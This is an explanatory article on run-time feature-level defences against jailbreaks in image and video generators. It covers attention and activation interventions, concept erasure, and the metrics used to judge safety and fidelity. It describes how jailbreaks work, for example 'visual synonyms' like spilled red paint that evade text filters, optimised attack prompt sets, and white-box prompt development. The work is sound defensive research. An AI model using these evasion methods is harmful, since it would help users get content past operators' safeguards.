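# Feature-level defences against jailbreaks in generative models: attention masking, activation suppression and semantic fidelity

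## What is a feature-level defence, and what does it change inside a model?

A generative model produces text, images or video from a written prompt. Companies that run these models forbid some kinds of output, such as sexual images and graphic violence, and add safety measures to block them. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get forbidden output from the model despite those measures. A feature-level defence tries to make jailbreaks fail by changing the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for a given input, while the model generates its output.

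Suppose someone asks an image generator for a bloody crime scene, and its operator does not allow gore. The operator can intervene in four ways. A filter can reject the prompt before the model runs. Engineers can edit the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that it draws blood badly for every user. The operator can leave the weights alone and change the activations during this one run. Or a classifier can inspect the finished picture and withhold it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), uses four slightly different levels, which are input, encoder, generator and output. Its generator level includes both weight edits and activation changes, although the two differ considerably in how much work they take and how many requests they affect.

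Prompt classifiers and image checkers are the most common defences in deployed systems, according to *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026). Neither changes the model's internal knowledge, as *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out, so anyone who bypasses them can use the full model.

A filter on words has a further weakness, because a prompt can describe a harmful picture in harmless words. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, call such prompts visual synonyms. Their illustration is spilled red paint, a phrase with nothing objectionable in it and a picture that can pass for blood. They state the condition in terms of the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into a vector, and of cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. With $s(a, b)$ for the similarity between the vectors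 of prompts $a$ and $b$, the condition amounts to

$$s(p_{\text{red}},\ p_{\text{blue}}) \ \ge\ s(p_{\text{red}},\ p_{\text{gore}}) + \delta$$

Here $p_{\text{red}}$ is the red-paint prompt, $p_{\text{blue}}$ a harmless comparison such as spilled blue paint, $p_{\text{gore}}$ an openly violent request and $\delta$ a positive margin. The text of the red-paint prompt is closer to the blue-paint prompt than to the violent one, but the image it produces is closer to the violent image. A text filter therefore has little evidence of harm to detect, and a blunt defence that suppresses everything red and wet would also spoil a request for ketchup. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, like the ketchup request, are called hard negatives.

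When a harmlessly worded prompt produces a harmful image, the model computes the harmful content at some point between reading the prompt and generating the image. Feature-level defences intervene in that computation.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Most current generators use some form of the transformer, a neural network that works on tokens: pieces of words in a text, small patches in an image. Each token starts as a vector and passes through a stack of layers, or blocks. Every block computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the token carries a running activation (the residual stream, in technical writing) from the first block to the last. For FLUX.1, an open image generator, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, describe this in a form that simplifies to

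$$X^{\ell+1} = X^{\ell} + R_{\ell}$$

where $X^{\ell}$ is the activation that enters block $\ell$ and $R_{\ell}$ the block's update. A defence can alter the update or the running total. If it alters only $R_{\ell}$, whatever earlier blocks have already added to $X^{\ell}$ goes through untouched.

Tokens exchange information through attention. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

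$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\right)V$$

Each token that receives information has a query, which is a row of $Q$, and each token that gives information has a key and a value, which are rows of $K$ and $V$. The model computes all three by multiplying the tokens' vectors by learned matrices. The dot product of a query and a key scores how well they match. Dividing it by $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with $D$. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

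In this invented example, one image patch has the query (2, 1, 0, 1), so $D = 4$ and $\sqrt{D} = 2$, and the prompt has three tokens.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spilled | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (1, 0) |
| red | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 4) |
| paint | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (2, 2) |

The patch receives 0.245 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 4) + 0.090 × (2, 2), or about (0.42, 2.84), most of it from "red". Halving the key of "red" lowers its scaled score from 2 to 1 and its weight to 0.42. Because the weights must still sum to 1, the weight of "spilled" rises to 0.42 and that of "paint" to 0.16. Changing one word's key therefore shifts the influence of all the others. Halving the value of "red" instead would leave the weights unchanged and weaken only that word's contribution.

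A layer runs several such operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. Huang and colleagues rely on the layer's attention output being a sum of one vector per head, which lets a defender measure or alter a single head's vector and leave the rest in place.

### How the prompt gets into the picture

A language model applies this machinery to text tokens and extends the text one token at a time. Most image and video generators work by denoising. Such a diffusion model starts from random noise $z_T$ and removes part of it at each of $T$ steps. The formula that Huang and colleagues give for one step splits into two parts:

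$$n_t = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, e), \qquad z_{t-1} = \mathcal{F}(z_t, n_t, t)$$

At each step, the network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the current state $z_t$ and the encoded prompt $e$ and produces $n_t$, an estimate of the noise in $z_t$. The rule $\mathcal{F}$ uses this estimate to compute a slightly cleaner state. After the last step, a decoder turns $z_0$ into pixels. The network in FLUX.1 also runs once per step, but *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) explains that it estimates a velocity along the path from noise to image. Konovalova and colleagues use 28 steps for FLUX.1-dev and 4 for FLUX.1-schnell, a version distilled for speed.

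The same layers run at every step, so a defender has to choose which layers to change and at which steps. *SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a defence for text-to-video models, recorded attention in 28 blocks at 20 steps, or 560 combinations of block and step.

Older image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 denoise with a U-Net, a network that condenses the picture to a coarse version and expands it again. The prompt enters through cross-attention. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes this design, in which the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the encoded text. Information flows only from the text to the image, and the encoded text stays the same throughout the run.

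FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a multimodal diffusion transformer, which joins text and image tokens in one sequence and runs a single attention operation, called joint attention, over all of them. For the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3, *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) gives a sequence of 4,429 tokens, with 4,096 for the image and 333 for the text. *Seg4Diff* (2025) divides the attention weights by query and key into image-to-image, image-to-text, text-to-image and text-to-text parts. Only the image-to-text part, with queries from the image and keys from the text, does what cross-attention does in a U-Net. The text-to-image part lets text tokens take up information about the image generated so far, which a U-Net's cross-attention does not allow.

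A defence that hooks into cross-attention cannot be used unchanged on FLUX.1, which has no cross-attention module. Konovalova and colleagues instead intervene on the text tokens' running activation after a block. Their method works mainly in the double-stream blocks, where text and image tokens have separate weights and meet only in joint attention. In the single-stream blocks, the two kinds of token share weights. *ReFlex* (2025) reports that FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. Some diffusion transformers still take in the prompt through cross-attention, as *NanoFLUX* (2026) notes, and Liang and colleagues treat cross-attention as the link from text to video in the models they defend.

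### Detecting, locating and changing a pattern

A feature-level defence works by detecting a pattern in the model's activations that is associated with harmful content, locating the steps, layers or heads that carry it, and changing the values there.

A study of a harmless fault shows all three. Image generators often leave out an object that the prompt names, such as the book in a request for a car and a book. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) ran FLUX.1-dev on prompts with two objects, recorded the key vectors of the object words during denoising, and labelled each case by whether the object appeared in the final image. They then trained a separate probe, a simple linear classifier, on the vectors from each attention head. Probes on early layers did hardly better than chance, presumably because the word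 tokens had not yet taken up much information from the image. The best probe in the middle layers predicted whether the object would appear with 91.0% accuracy.

The same accuracies told Baek and colleagues where to act. FLUX.1-dev has 1,368 heads (24 in each of its 57 blocks), and they kept the best 300, all above 80%. To change the pattern they took the average key when the object was missing, subtracted the average key when it was present, and scaled the difference to length 1. With $\theta$ for the resulting direction, they altered the key $k_c$ of the object word in each chosen head during the early part of denoising:

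$$k_c \leftarrow k_c + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

The factor $\sigma$ is the spread of the recorded keys along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method adds the direction of omission, which exaggerates the internal sign that the object is missing, and the model then tends to draw it. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear, the score for two objects rose from 0.81 to 0.92, and for six objects from 0.18 to 0.40.

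Researchers call a direction such as $\theta$ a steering vector. A safety method typically subtracts a direction linked to harmful content. Subtracting it also tests whether the model uses that information. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but only an intervention that changes the picture shows that the model uses it.

Liu and colleagues distinguish discriminative defences, which only classify, from transformative ones, which alter what the model generates. NEARSIDE, a discriminative method in their survey, projects the hidden states of a vision-language model onto an attack direction and flags inputs that score above a threshold. It reads activations but does not change them, so it is not a feature-level defence in the strict sense. AEGIS both detects attacks and changes activations. Working only at heads that its designers selected beforehand,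 it compares each head's vector with one recorded for an openly harmful prompt and pushes it away from the recorded vector. The closer the match, the harder it pushes, and a rule that sets a defence's strength in this way is called a gate.

### Temporary changes and permanent ones

The main alternative inside the model is concept erasure, which edits the weights to remove an unwanted concept permanently. *DTVI* (2026) describes one such method, ESD, which fine-tunes the weights using only the concept's name as guidance. Another, UCE, calculates new attention weights from a formula, without retraining, though Konovalova and colleagues judge that such edits often fail to remove concrete objects from models like FLUX.1.

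According to *TEA* (2026), erasure by training lasts, but it takes a lot of computation and can damage images for unrelated prompts. Run-time methods avoid the training, but they add overhead to every request and remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Larger models have made training somewhat less practical. Konovalova and colleagues report that the early erasure methods were developed for U-Nets that typically had under 1 billion parameters, while FLUX.1 has 12 billion, and they consider fine-tuning a model of that size impractical because of the computation required.

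A temporary change can also depend on the request, whereas an edit to the weights is present in every run for every user. If the gate works well, the defence acts on a request for a bloody crime scene but not on one for ketchup. However, a temporary change leaves the harmful knowledge in the model. Konovalova and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their method for hosted models, as a complement to erasure.

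### The defender's problem, and who can solve it

A defence that blanked every video would be perfectly safe. Liang and colleagues rule it out by writing the defender's aim as a constrained problem:

$$\min_{\mathcal{F}_\phi}\ \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}_\theta \circ \mathcal{F}_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{M}_\theta \circ \mathcal{F}_\phi) \ge \tau$$

$\mathcal{M}_\theta$ is the model with its weights $\theta$ frozen, and $\mathcal{F}_\phi$ is the defence attached to it. The risk $\mathcal{R}$ is the probability that a prompt drawn from a set of attacks yields an unsafe video. The usefulness $\mathcal{U}$ is the average similarity between prompt and video over harmless prompts. It measures semantic fidelity, which is how well the output matches the meaning of the prompt with the defence on. The defender wants to minimise risk while keeping usefulness at or above the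 floor $\tau$.

This is a sensible way to state the problem, but both terms have limits. The risk is measured on a particular collection of attacks, so a low value is weak evidence about attacks outside it. The usefulness is an average, which can hide severe damage to a few prompts. If a defence left 99 of 100 harmless prompts at a similarity of 1 and reduced the last to 0, $\mathcal{U}$ would still be 0.99, and the ruined prompt might well be the one about ketchup. SafeCA also does not solve the problem mathematically. It applies rules of fixed strength to the attention features, and the resulting risk and usefulness are then measured.

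The difficulty of defending a model depends on what the attacker can access. Liang and colleagues assume black-box access, where the attacker can enter prompts but cannot see the model's parameters or activations. Huang and colleagues also consider white-box access, where the attacker has the weights and can use calculus to find which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to producing a forbidden image. Grey-box access falls between the two, but its definition varies. Liu and colleagues use the term for partial knowledge, such as possession of the text encoder, while Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion*, use it for an attacker who can see the intermediate results at each denoising step.

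An attacker who runs the weights on their own computer doesn't need to defeat a run-time defence, because they can leave it out. White-box access matters here when the attacker studies a copy of the model to develop a prompt, then sends that prompt to a hosted version with the defence switched on.

A feature-level defence changes a model's activations, so it has to be installed by whoever runs the model. Huang and colleagues describe this defender as a "model governor", an administrator with full access to the deployed system, who prefers run-time changes because retraining for every new threat is too expensive. A business that rents a model through a prompt interface cannot install such a defence because it has no access to the activations. Liang and colleagues faced this limit with Sora, OpenAI's closed video generator, and had to rewrite the prompt instead.

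## How are safety and semantic fidelity measured, and what do the measures miss?

The defender wants low risk and high usefulness, and researchers have to estimate both from samples. For the risk, they run a set of attack prompts through the defended model and count the harmful outputs. The result is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[h(x_i) > \theta\right]$$

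Here $N$ is the number of attack prompts, $x_i$ the output for prompt $i$, $h$ a scorer that rates how harmful an output is, and $\theta$ a threshold. The bracket is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. A lower ASR is better for the defender. Besides the defence, ASR depends on the prompts, the scorer and the threshold, which differ between papers.

### Classifiers, model judges and human raters

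The usual scorer for nudity is NudeNet, which detects body parts in an image and gives each detection a confidence between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful if NudeNet finds any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies, with a confidence above 0.5. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026), which presents a defence for FLUX.1-dev, uses a threshold of 0.6 and lists only genitalia, breasts and buttocks. Konovalova and colleagues also use 0.6 but report the number of detections instead of the share of images, so a picture with three exposed body parts counts three times.

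In an invented set of four images, a detector finds a bare belly in the first (confidence 0.72), an exposed breast in the second (0.55), a breast, buttocks and genitalia in the third (all above 0.6), and nothing in the fourth. The attack success rate is 75% under the rule in AEGIS but 25% under the rule that Azam and colleagues use. Counting detections with a threshold of 0.6 gives 3 or 4, depending on whether bellies are included.

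The list of body parts also affects real results. In Huang and colleagues' breakdown, undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 313 detections on 300 prompts, and 147 of them were bellies, feet or armpits. For AdvUnlearn, a rival method that retrains the text encoder, 77 of the 79 detections on one set of attack prompts were armpits. Without armpits on the list, at most two of those attacks would have counted as successes.

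Detectors also miss unsafe images and flag safe ones. *ASCG* (2026) shows that NudeNet can label swimwear and athletic clothing as unsafe, so a defence can score better by removing harmless skin. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on real photographs and found an overall accuracy of 68%, with 21.06% missed detections and 0.11% false detections. An ASR based on such a detector may therefore be too high or too low, depending on the images and on what the researcher regards as harmful.

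Huang and colleagues measure violence with a classifier from an earlier project, Unsafe Diffusion. It encodes the image with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as comparable vectors, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three safety checkers with human labels on 400 generated images. Unsafe Diffusion agreed with the labels on 73.5%, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker on 59.0% and a commercial moderation service on 89.2%. The labels covered unsafe content in general, so the figure for violence alone could be higher or lower. Even so, a difference of two or three points between defences is weak evidence that one is safer if the classifier disagrees with people on about a quarter of the images.

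People do not always agree with one another either. The two annotators in that study reached a Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.786 before they settled their differences. This statistic corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share that chance alone would produce. If chance would produce agreement on half the images, 0.786 corresponds to agreement on about 89% of them.

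Many papers now add a vision-language model as a judge, giving it the image and a question about it. Such a judge can recognise harms other than visible body parts, and it helps avoid circular tests. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that using NudeNet both to guide a defence and to score it biases the safety results. It therefore adds two judges, LLaVA-1.5, which answers yes or no, and GPT-4o, which gives a probability. GPT-4o declined to score some unsafe images, and the paper counts every declined image as unsafe. This is cautious, but it makes the measured ASR depend partly on when GPT-4o refuses to answer.

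Liang and colleagues report an automatic attack success rate (ASR), a harmfulness score from GPT-4o and an ASR from human raters. On CogVideo, an open video model, SafeCA lowered the automatic ASR by about 35 points, from 62.14% to 27.56%, but the human ASR by only 27 points, from 60.41% to 33.41%. With the defence on, human raters still saw harm in some videos that were rated safe automatically.

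### The prompts behind the percentages

An ASR is also specific to the prompts. These are the main sets, with the way particular papers use them.

| Prompt set | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, in seven categories, among them hate, violence and sexual content | All of them (Konovalova and colleagues); 300 each for nudity and violence (Huang and colleagues) |
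| Ring-A-Bell | Prompts that an algorithm has optimised to bring out a forbidden concept | 95 for nudity, 235 for violence (Huang and colleagues) |
| MMA-Diffusion | Optimised attack prompts | Nudity only (Huang and colleagues) |
| T2VSafetyBench | Over 5,000 risky prompts for video models, in 14 categories | 280 jailbreak prompts in 12 categories (Liang and colleagues) |
| SafeWatch | Prompts for unsafe videos | 300 jailbreak prompts in six categories (Liang and colleagues) |
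| MS-COCO captions | Descriptions of everyday photographs, which serve as harmless prompts | 1,000 (Huang and colleagues); 5,000 (Konovalova and colleagues) |

The choice of prompt set can matter as much as the choice of defence. Using the same NudeNet rule on undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4, Huang and colleagues measured a nudity attack success rate of 45% on I2P, 73% on MMA-Diffusion, 94% on Ring-A-Bell and 98% on their own visual synonyms. Their version of I2P is also harder than the original, because they sampled only from prompts with a recorded inappropriate-image rate of at least 50%.

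Nobody can rank AEGIS against SHIFT from their published numbers. AEGIS has an ASR of 2% for nudity on 300 selected I2P prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a threshold of 0.5. SHIFT reduces detections from 612 to 105 on all of I2P, with FLUX.1-schnell and a threshold of 0.6. A fair ranking needs both methods in one experiment, on the same model, prompts and scorer. Even then, the results may favour the experimenters' own method. Konovalova and colleagues note that several rival methods were ported to FLUX.1 from older models without recommended settings, which makes it hard to run them at their best.

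### Two meanings of fidelity

Papers use "fidelity" to mean either how closely an image matches the prompt or how closely it matches what the same model would have produced with the defence off.

The standard measure of closeness to the prompt is the CLIP score. It is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vector of the image $x$ and that of the prompt $p$, usually multiplied by 100:

$$\text{CLIP}(x, p) = 100 \cdot \cos\left(E_{\text{image}}(x),\ E_{\text{text}}(p)\right)$$

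Higher scores are better, but even good images score far below 100. On MS-COCO captions, undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 30.85. When Huang and colleagues applied their intervention to randomly chosen attention heads, the images collapsed and the average fell to 22.12 with the settings for nudity and 19.02 with those for violence. Because ruining the images lowered the score by only about 9 to 12 points, a loss of 1 point deserves attention. Differences of a quarter of a point are too small to matter, since the same paper gives both 30.56 and 30.81 for undefended FLUX.1.

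A single similarity score also reveals little about whether an image combines objects, colours and counts correctly. If a prompt asks for a red car and two blue books, an image with a blue car and one red book might still score well. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore used structured tests, including GenEval, which checks single objects, colours, counts and pairs of objects separately. Many safety interventions noticeably reduced performance on these tests, including AdvUnlearn, which did very well on safety. The paper argues for its own method, which it reports as an exception, but its case for testing composition separately does not depend on that claim.

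The structural similarity index, SSIM, measures closeness to the undefended output. It compares the same small patch in two images, $x$ and $y$, and averages the result over all patches:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average brightness of each patch, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ the variances, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that keep the fraction stable. Identical images score 1, and a higher score means the images are more similar.

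Suppose the prompt is "a red kite above a beach". The undefended model puts the kite on the left, and the defended model draws an equally good picture with the kite on the right. Both images match the prompt and would have similar CLIP scores. But one has sky where the other has a kite, so the covariance of those patches drops towards zero and SSIM is low. A low SSIM shows that the defence changed the picture, but not whether the change made it worse.

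Liang and colleagues mix the two meanings. Their usefulness term $\mathcal{U}$ compares each video with its prompt, but for 100 harmless prompts they report SSIM and $D_{\text{semantic}}$, which they describe as a distance between visual features (lower is better). The undefended model scores exactly 1 on SSIM and exactly 0 on $D_{\text{semantic}}$, as it must if each video is compared with its undefended version. These scores measure how far SafeCA moves a video from the original, but not whether the altered video still matches the prompt.

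The third measure, temporal LPIPS, concerns smoothness. LPIPS compares two images using features that a neural network extracts from them, and the temporal version compares successive frames of one video. Lower is better, although a video frozen on its first frame would score a perfect 0. The undefended model scores 0.0605 and SafeCA scores 0.0585. A keyword filter scores 0.0632, which is 0.0027 above the undefended model, even though it left the harmless videos unchanged according to the other two measures. If unchanged videos can differ by this much, SafeCA's advantage of 0.0020 is no evidence of smoother video.

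### Measures for whole sets of images

The Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, compares two collections of images. A neural network turns every image into a feature vector, and FID measures the distance between the two clouds of vectors from their means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

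FID compares generated images with a reference collection, usually of real photographs, and a lower score is better. It mainly measures whether the output as a whole looks realistic and varied. The formula does not use the prompts, so if 1,000 good images, one for each caption, were shuffled among the captions, FID would stay exactly the same even though almost every image would no longer match its caption. The average CLIP score would drop sharply.

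FID values from different papers are no more comparable than ASRs. FID tends to be higher for smaller sets of images, which probably explains much of the gap between Huang and colleagues' 67.49 for undefended FLUX.1-dev on 1,000 captions and Konovalova and colleagues' 31.63 for FLUX.1-schnell on 5,000. The reference images can also change within one paper. When Konovalova and colleagues remove a cartoon character, they calculate FID between the original and altered images, so it measures closeness to the undefended model.

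### The counterparts for language models

Language models don't produce images to compare, so researchers test whether a model can still perform ordinary tasks with the defence in place. One common measure is accuracy on a knowledge test such as MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A defence should leave the score unchanged. But each answer is a single letter, so a defence could make long responses rambling or repetitive without lowering the score.

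A second check is the pass rate on harmless requests, the share that the model answers properly. Over-refusal tests, the text equivalent of the ketchup prompt, use only harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. These tests are particularly important for gated defences, because an ordinary exam question is unlikely to trigger the gate, so a perfect MMLU score may only show that the defence was inactive during the test.

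### Over-refusal and side effects in image models

The same problem affects MS-COCO captions. A caption about a dog on a sofa rarely activates a defence against nudity, so good scores on such captions are weak evidence of how the defence handles prompts closer to the boundary. Huang and colleagues did test hard negatives, such as a chef chopping tomatoes and a mannequin in beige shapewear, but only five per concept. AEGIS had a higher average CLIP score on the nudity set than the undefended model (35.32 against 33.12), but five prompts are too few to show that a defence improves harmless images. Huang and colleagues also note that many rival methods do well on hard negatives because they barely react to visual synonyms.

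Larger sets now exist, such as *OVERT* (2025), which contains 4,600 harmless prompts that seem risky and 1,785 unsafe prompts, in nine categories. The unsafe prompts are essential because a model with no safety measures would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. OVERT measures refusals, but a feature-level defence usually returns an image, perhaps with the tomatoes turned grey. Testing such a defence with these prompts therefore requires checking the content of each image, because counting refusals would miss such changes.

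Research on concept erasure also tests for unintended damage to other concepts. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) uses 13 concepts. Whenever one is erased, the other 12 serve as controls, and 10 images of each are scored with CLIP and checked by an image classifier. Erasing Van Gogh also affected pictures of churches and the style of Picasso.

Control concepts unrelated to the erased one can miss the worst damage, which tends to fall on similar concepts. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) measures accuracy on similar concepts separately and found that it generally fell. After "koala" was removed, models had trouble with "tree kangaroo". *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found the same for concepts related to the dog breed English Springer. It also found that "bell cote" and "oboe" suffered whichever concept was erased. Before any erasure,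 the model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the tested concepts. A fair set of controls should therefore include concepts that the model already draws badly.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces SEE, an automated benchmark that tests for harm to neighbouring concepts, evasion and attribute leakage. In evasion, the erased concept still appears when the prompt describes it in another way. In attribute leakage, a property such as colour or material ends up on the wrong object. In the benchmark's tests, models still drew objects that looked like couches and teddy bears after a whole list of concepts was erased at once. Erasing the list step by step worked better. SEE covers only everyday objects and properties that software can verify, so it does not cover nudity or violence.

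These benchmarks mostly concern permanent edits, but the same tests could measure whether a gated defence that suppresses the koala spares the tree kangaroo.

### When the prompt itself asks for harm

An operator who receives a request for an image of a bloody crime scene can refuse, return a blank image, or return the scene without the blood. All three count as failed attacks, so the attack success rate (ASR) cannot distinguish them.

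Fidelity measures can also penalise a successful defence. When a prompt asks for blood, removing the blood makes the image match the prompt less closely, which lowers the CLIP score. Konovalova and colleagues therefore treat a lower CLIP score as a good result for the concept they remove and a bad one for everything else. SSIM has a related flaw, because it gives a defended image a higher score for staying close to the harmful original. Visual synonyms are an exception, because a picture of spilled red paint is both safe and faithful to a prompt that asks for spilled red paint.

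Most papers measure safety on harmful prompts and fidelity only on harmless ones. *ASCG* explains that a defence can therefore keep its quality on harmless prompts but produce unrecognisable images on sensitive ones, which the detector passes because it finds nothing in them. The random-head experiment in AEGIS shows how easily this happens, as its collapsed images had a nudity ASR of 0 to 1%. The FID on harmless captions revealed the damage by rising above 260, but it would not reveal the damage from a gated defence that ruined only the images for suspicious prompts.

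Evaluations should also measure fidelity on the harmful prompts, by asking people or a model judge whether the harmless part of the scene is still there. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) did this with human raters, who saw the original image beside the unlabelled outputs of four methods in random order. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' $\kappa$ (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.462. This suggests that people differ over what a safe version should preserve.

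A safe version is usually the most useful response when the request has a harmless part worth keeping. *SafeEditor* (2025) argues this for a method that edits the finished image, and reports that the method rejects fewer harmless images than filters do. If the forbidden content is the whole point of the request, a refusal is better because it makes clear to the user what happened. A test should therefore report each outcome separately. If 100 attack prompts yield 5 harmful images, 60 unrecognisable ones and 35 safe versions of the scene, the ASR is a low 5%, but only 35 prompts produced a usable picture that the operator allows.

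## What do jailbreak prompts look like inside a model?

Feature-level defences assume that harmful intent hidden in the wording of a prompt still leaves a pattern in the model's activations. A defender can use that pattern only if it is similar from one jailbreak to the next and different from what harmless prompts produce. It also has to be part of the process that generates the harm, or changing it will not change the output.

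### Video: two groups of prompts drift apart

Before Liang and colleagues built SafeCA, they compared 128 jailbreak prompts with 128 clean prompts that they describe as similar in meaning. They recorded cross-attention features at 20 denoising steps in 28 blocks. For these features they computed a separability ratio, which divides the distance between the two groups by the spread within them. They describe the ratio in words. A standard formula with the same ingredients is Fisher's criterion:

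$$F = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{jail}} + \sigma^2_{\text{clean}}}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the group averages and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances within each group. In an invented example for a single feature, the jailbreak prompts average 5 and the clean prompts average 4 at an early step, and both groups have a variance of 1, so the ratio is 1/2. If the averages later move to 7 and 4 and both variances fall to 0.5, the ratio rises to 9.

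Liang and colleagues found a steady rise of this kind over the denoising steps, with the largest differences in the deep blocks. They call this rise cumulative separation. They think a jailbreak introduces a small deviation early in the run, which later steps and deeper layers amplify.

The rise could also come from denoising itself, since every run starts from noise and any subject becomes more distinct as the noise disappears. Videos of kitchens and videos of beaches would probably also become easier to tell apart, most clearly in the deep blocks. Comparing two harmless groups with different subjects would show how much of the rise is due to harm.

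The comparison also covers only cross-attention. Liang and colleagues hypothesise that jailbreaks act mainly through cross-attention, and that self-attention and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, have little influence. Recordings from cross-attention alone cannot test this hypothesis, because the other layers might separate the prompts just as well.

### Images: harmless words that converge on a harmful picture

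Visual synonyms are a harder case, since their text is close to that of harmless prompts. Huang and colleagues traced them through Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the help of an anchor, one openly harmful prompt for each concept. The anchor for violence is "A photo of a bloody violent scene". They ran the anchor and the prompt under study through the model and compared the activations at the same layer and step:

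$$S_{l,t}(c) = \cos\big(h_l(c,t),\ h_l(a,t)\big)$$

Here $h_l(c,t)$ is the activation of layer $l$ at step $t$ for prompt $c$, and $a$ is the anchor. To plot the similarities over time, they rescaled them so that harmless prompts sit at 0 and openly harmful prompts at 1, which amounts to

$$\tilde{S}_t = \frac{\bar{S}_t(\text{synonym}) - \bar{S}_t(\text{harmless})}{\bar{S}_t(\text{explicit}) - \bar{S}_t(\text{harmless})}$$

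with $\bar{S}_t$ for the average similarity at step $t$. If harmless prompts average 0.30 and explicit ones 0.70, a synonym average of 0.34 becomes 0.1 and one of 0.62 becomes 0.8.

The synonyms stayed close to the harmless prompts during the early steps, then moved towards the explicit ones. A defence that examined only the first few steps would therefore have little evidence to distinguish red paint from blue. The curve shows when this change happens but not how large it is, because the rescaling would stretch even averages of 0.50 and 0.52 to 0 and 1.

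High similarity to the anchor does not by itself tell a defender where to intervene, since harmless prompts can share colours and shapes with it. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier for each concept on 60 visual synonyms and 60 harmless prompts, with the similarities at every layer and step as inputs. They used a logistic Lasso, a form of regression that minimises

$$\sum_{i}\Big[-y_i\log\hat{y}_i - (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\Big] + \lambda\sum_{l,t}|\eta_{l,t}|$$

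The label $y_i$ is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted probability that the prompt is unsafe. The first sum is small when predictions match labels. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit of weight $\eta_{l,t}$ on an input. An input that improves the predictions by less than its penalty gets a weight of exactly 0, so only a few layers and steps keep nonzero weights.

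Huang and colleagues first scored layers and kept the top 5%, then scored the attention heads in those layers by summing each head's absolute weights over all steps. For violence, about 10% of the heads held nearly 70% of the total weight. The weight for visual synonyms was concentrated in deep cross-attention layers, while a separate regression on explicit prompts showed strong signals in early layers.

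The 70% is a share of the weight in a classifier, not a measure of contribution to the blood in the picture. A Lasso also concentrates weight by design. When two heads carry almost the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the other, even though the dropped head may matter just as much to the image.

The two groups of prompts may also differ in ways other than harm. A language model produced the synonyms by rewriting harmful prompts, while GPT-4o wrote the harmless prompts as simple descriptions. The classifier could have relied partly on the style of the prompts, or on the presence of red liquids in general. Adding ketchup and chopped tomatoes to the harmless group would push the classifier towards heads that distinguish blood from other red things.

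Huang and colleagues checked their selection by comparing the top five heads with five random ones. For each head, they ranked all runs by their highest similarity to the anchor and kept the top 20, which gives 100 peaks per group. They counted how many of these peaks came from unsafe prompts.

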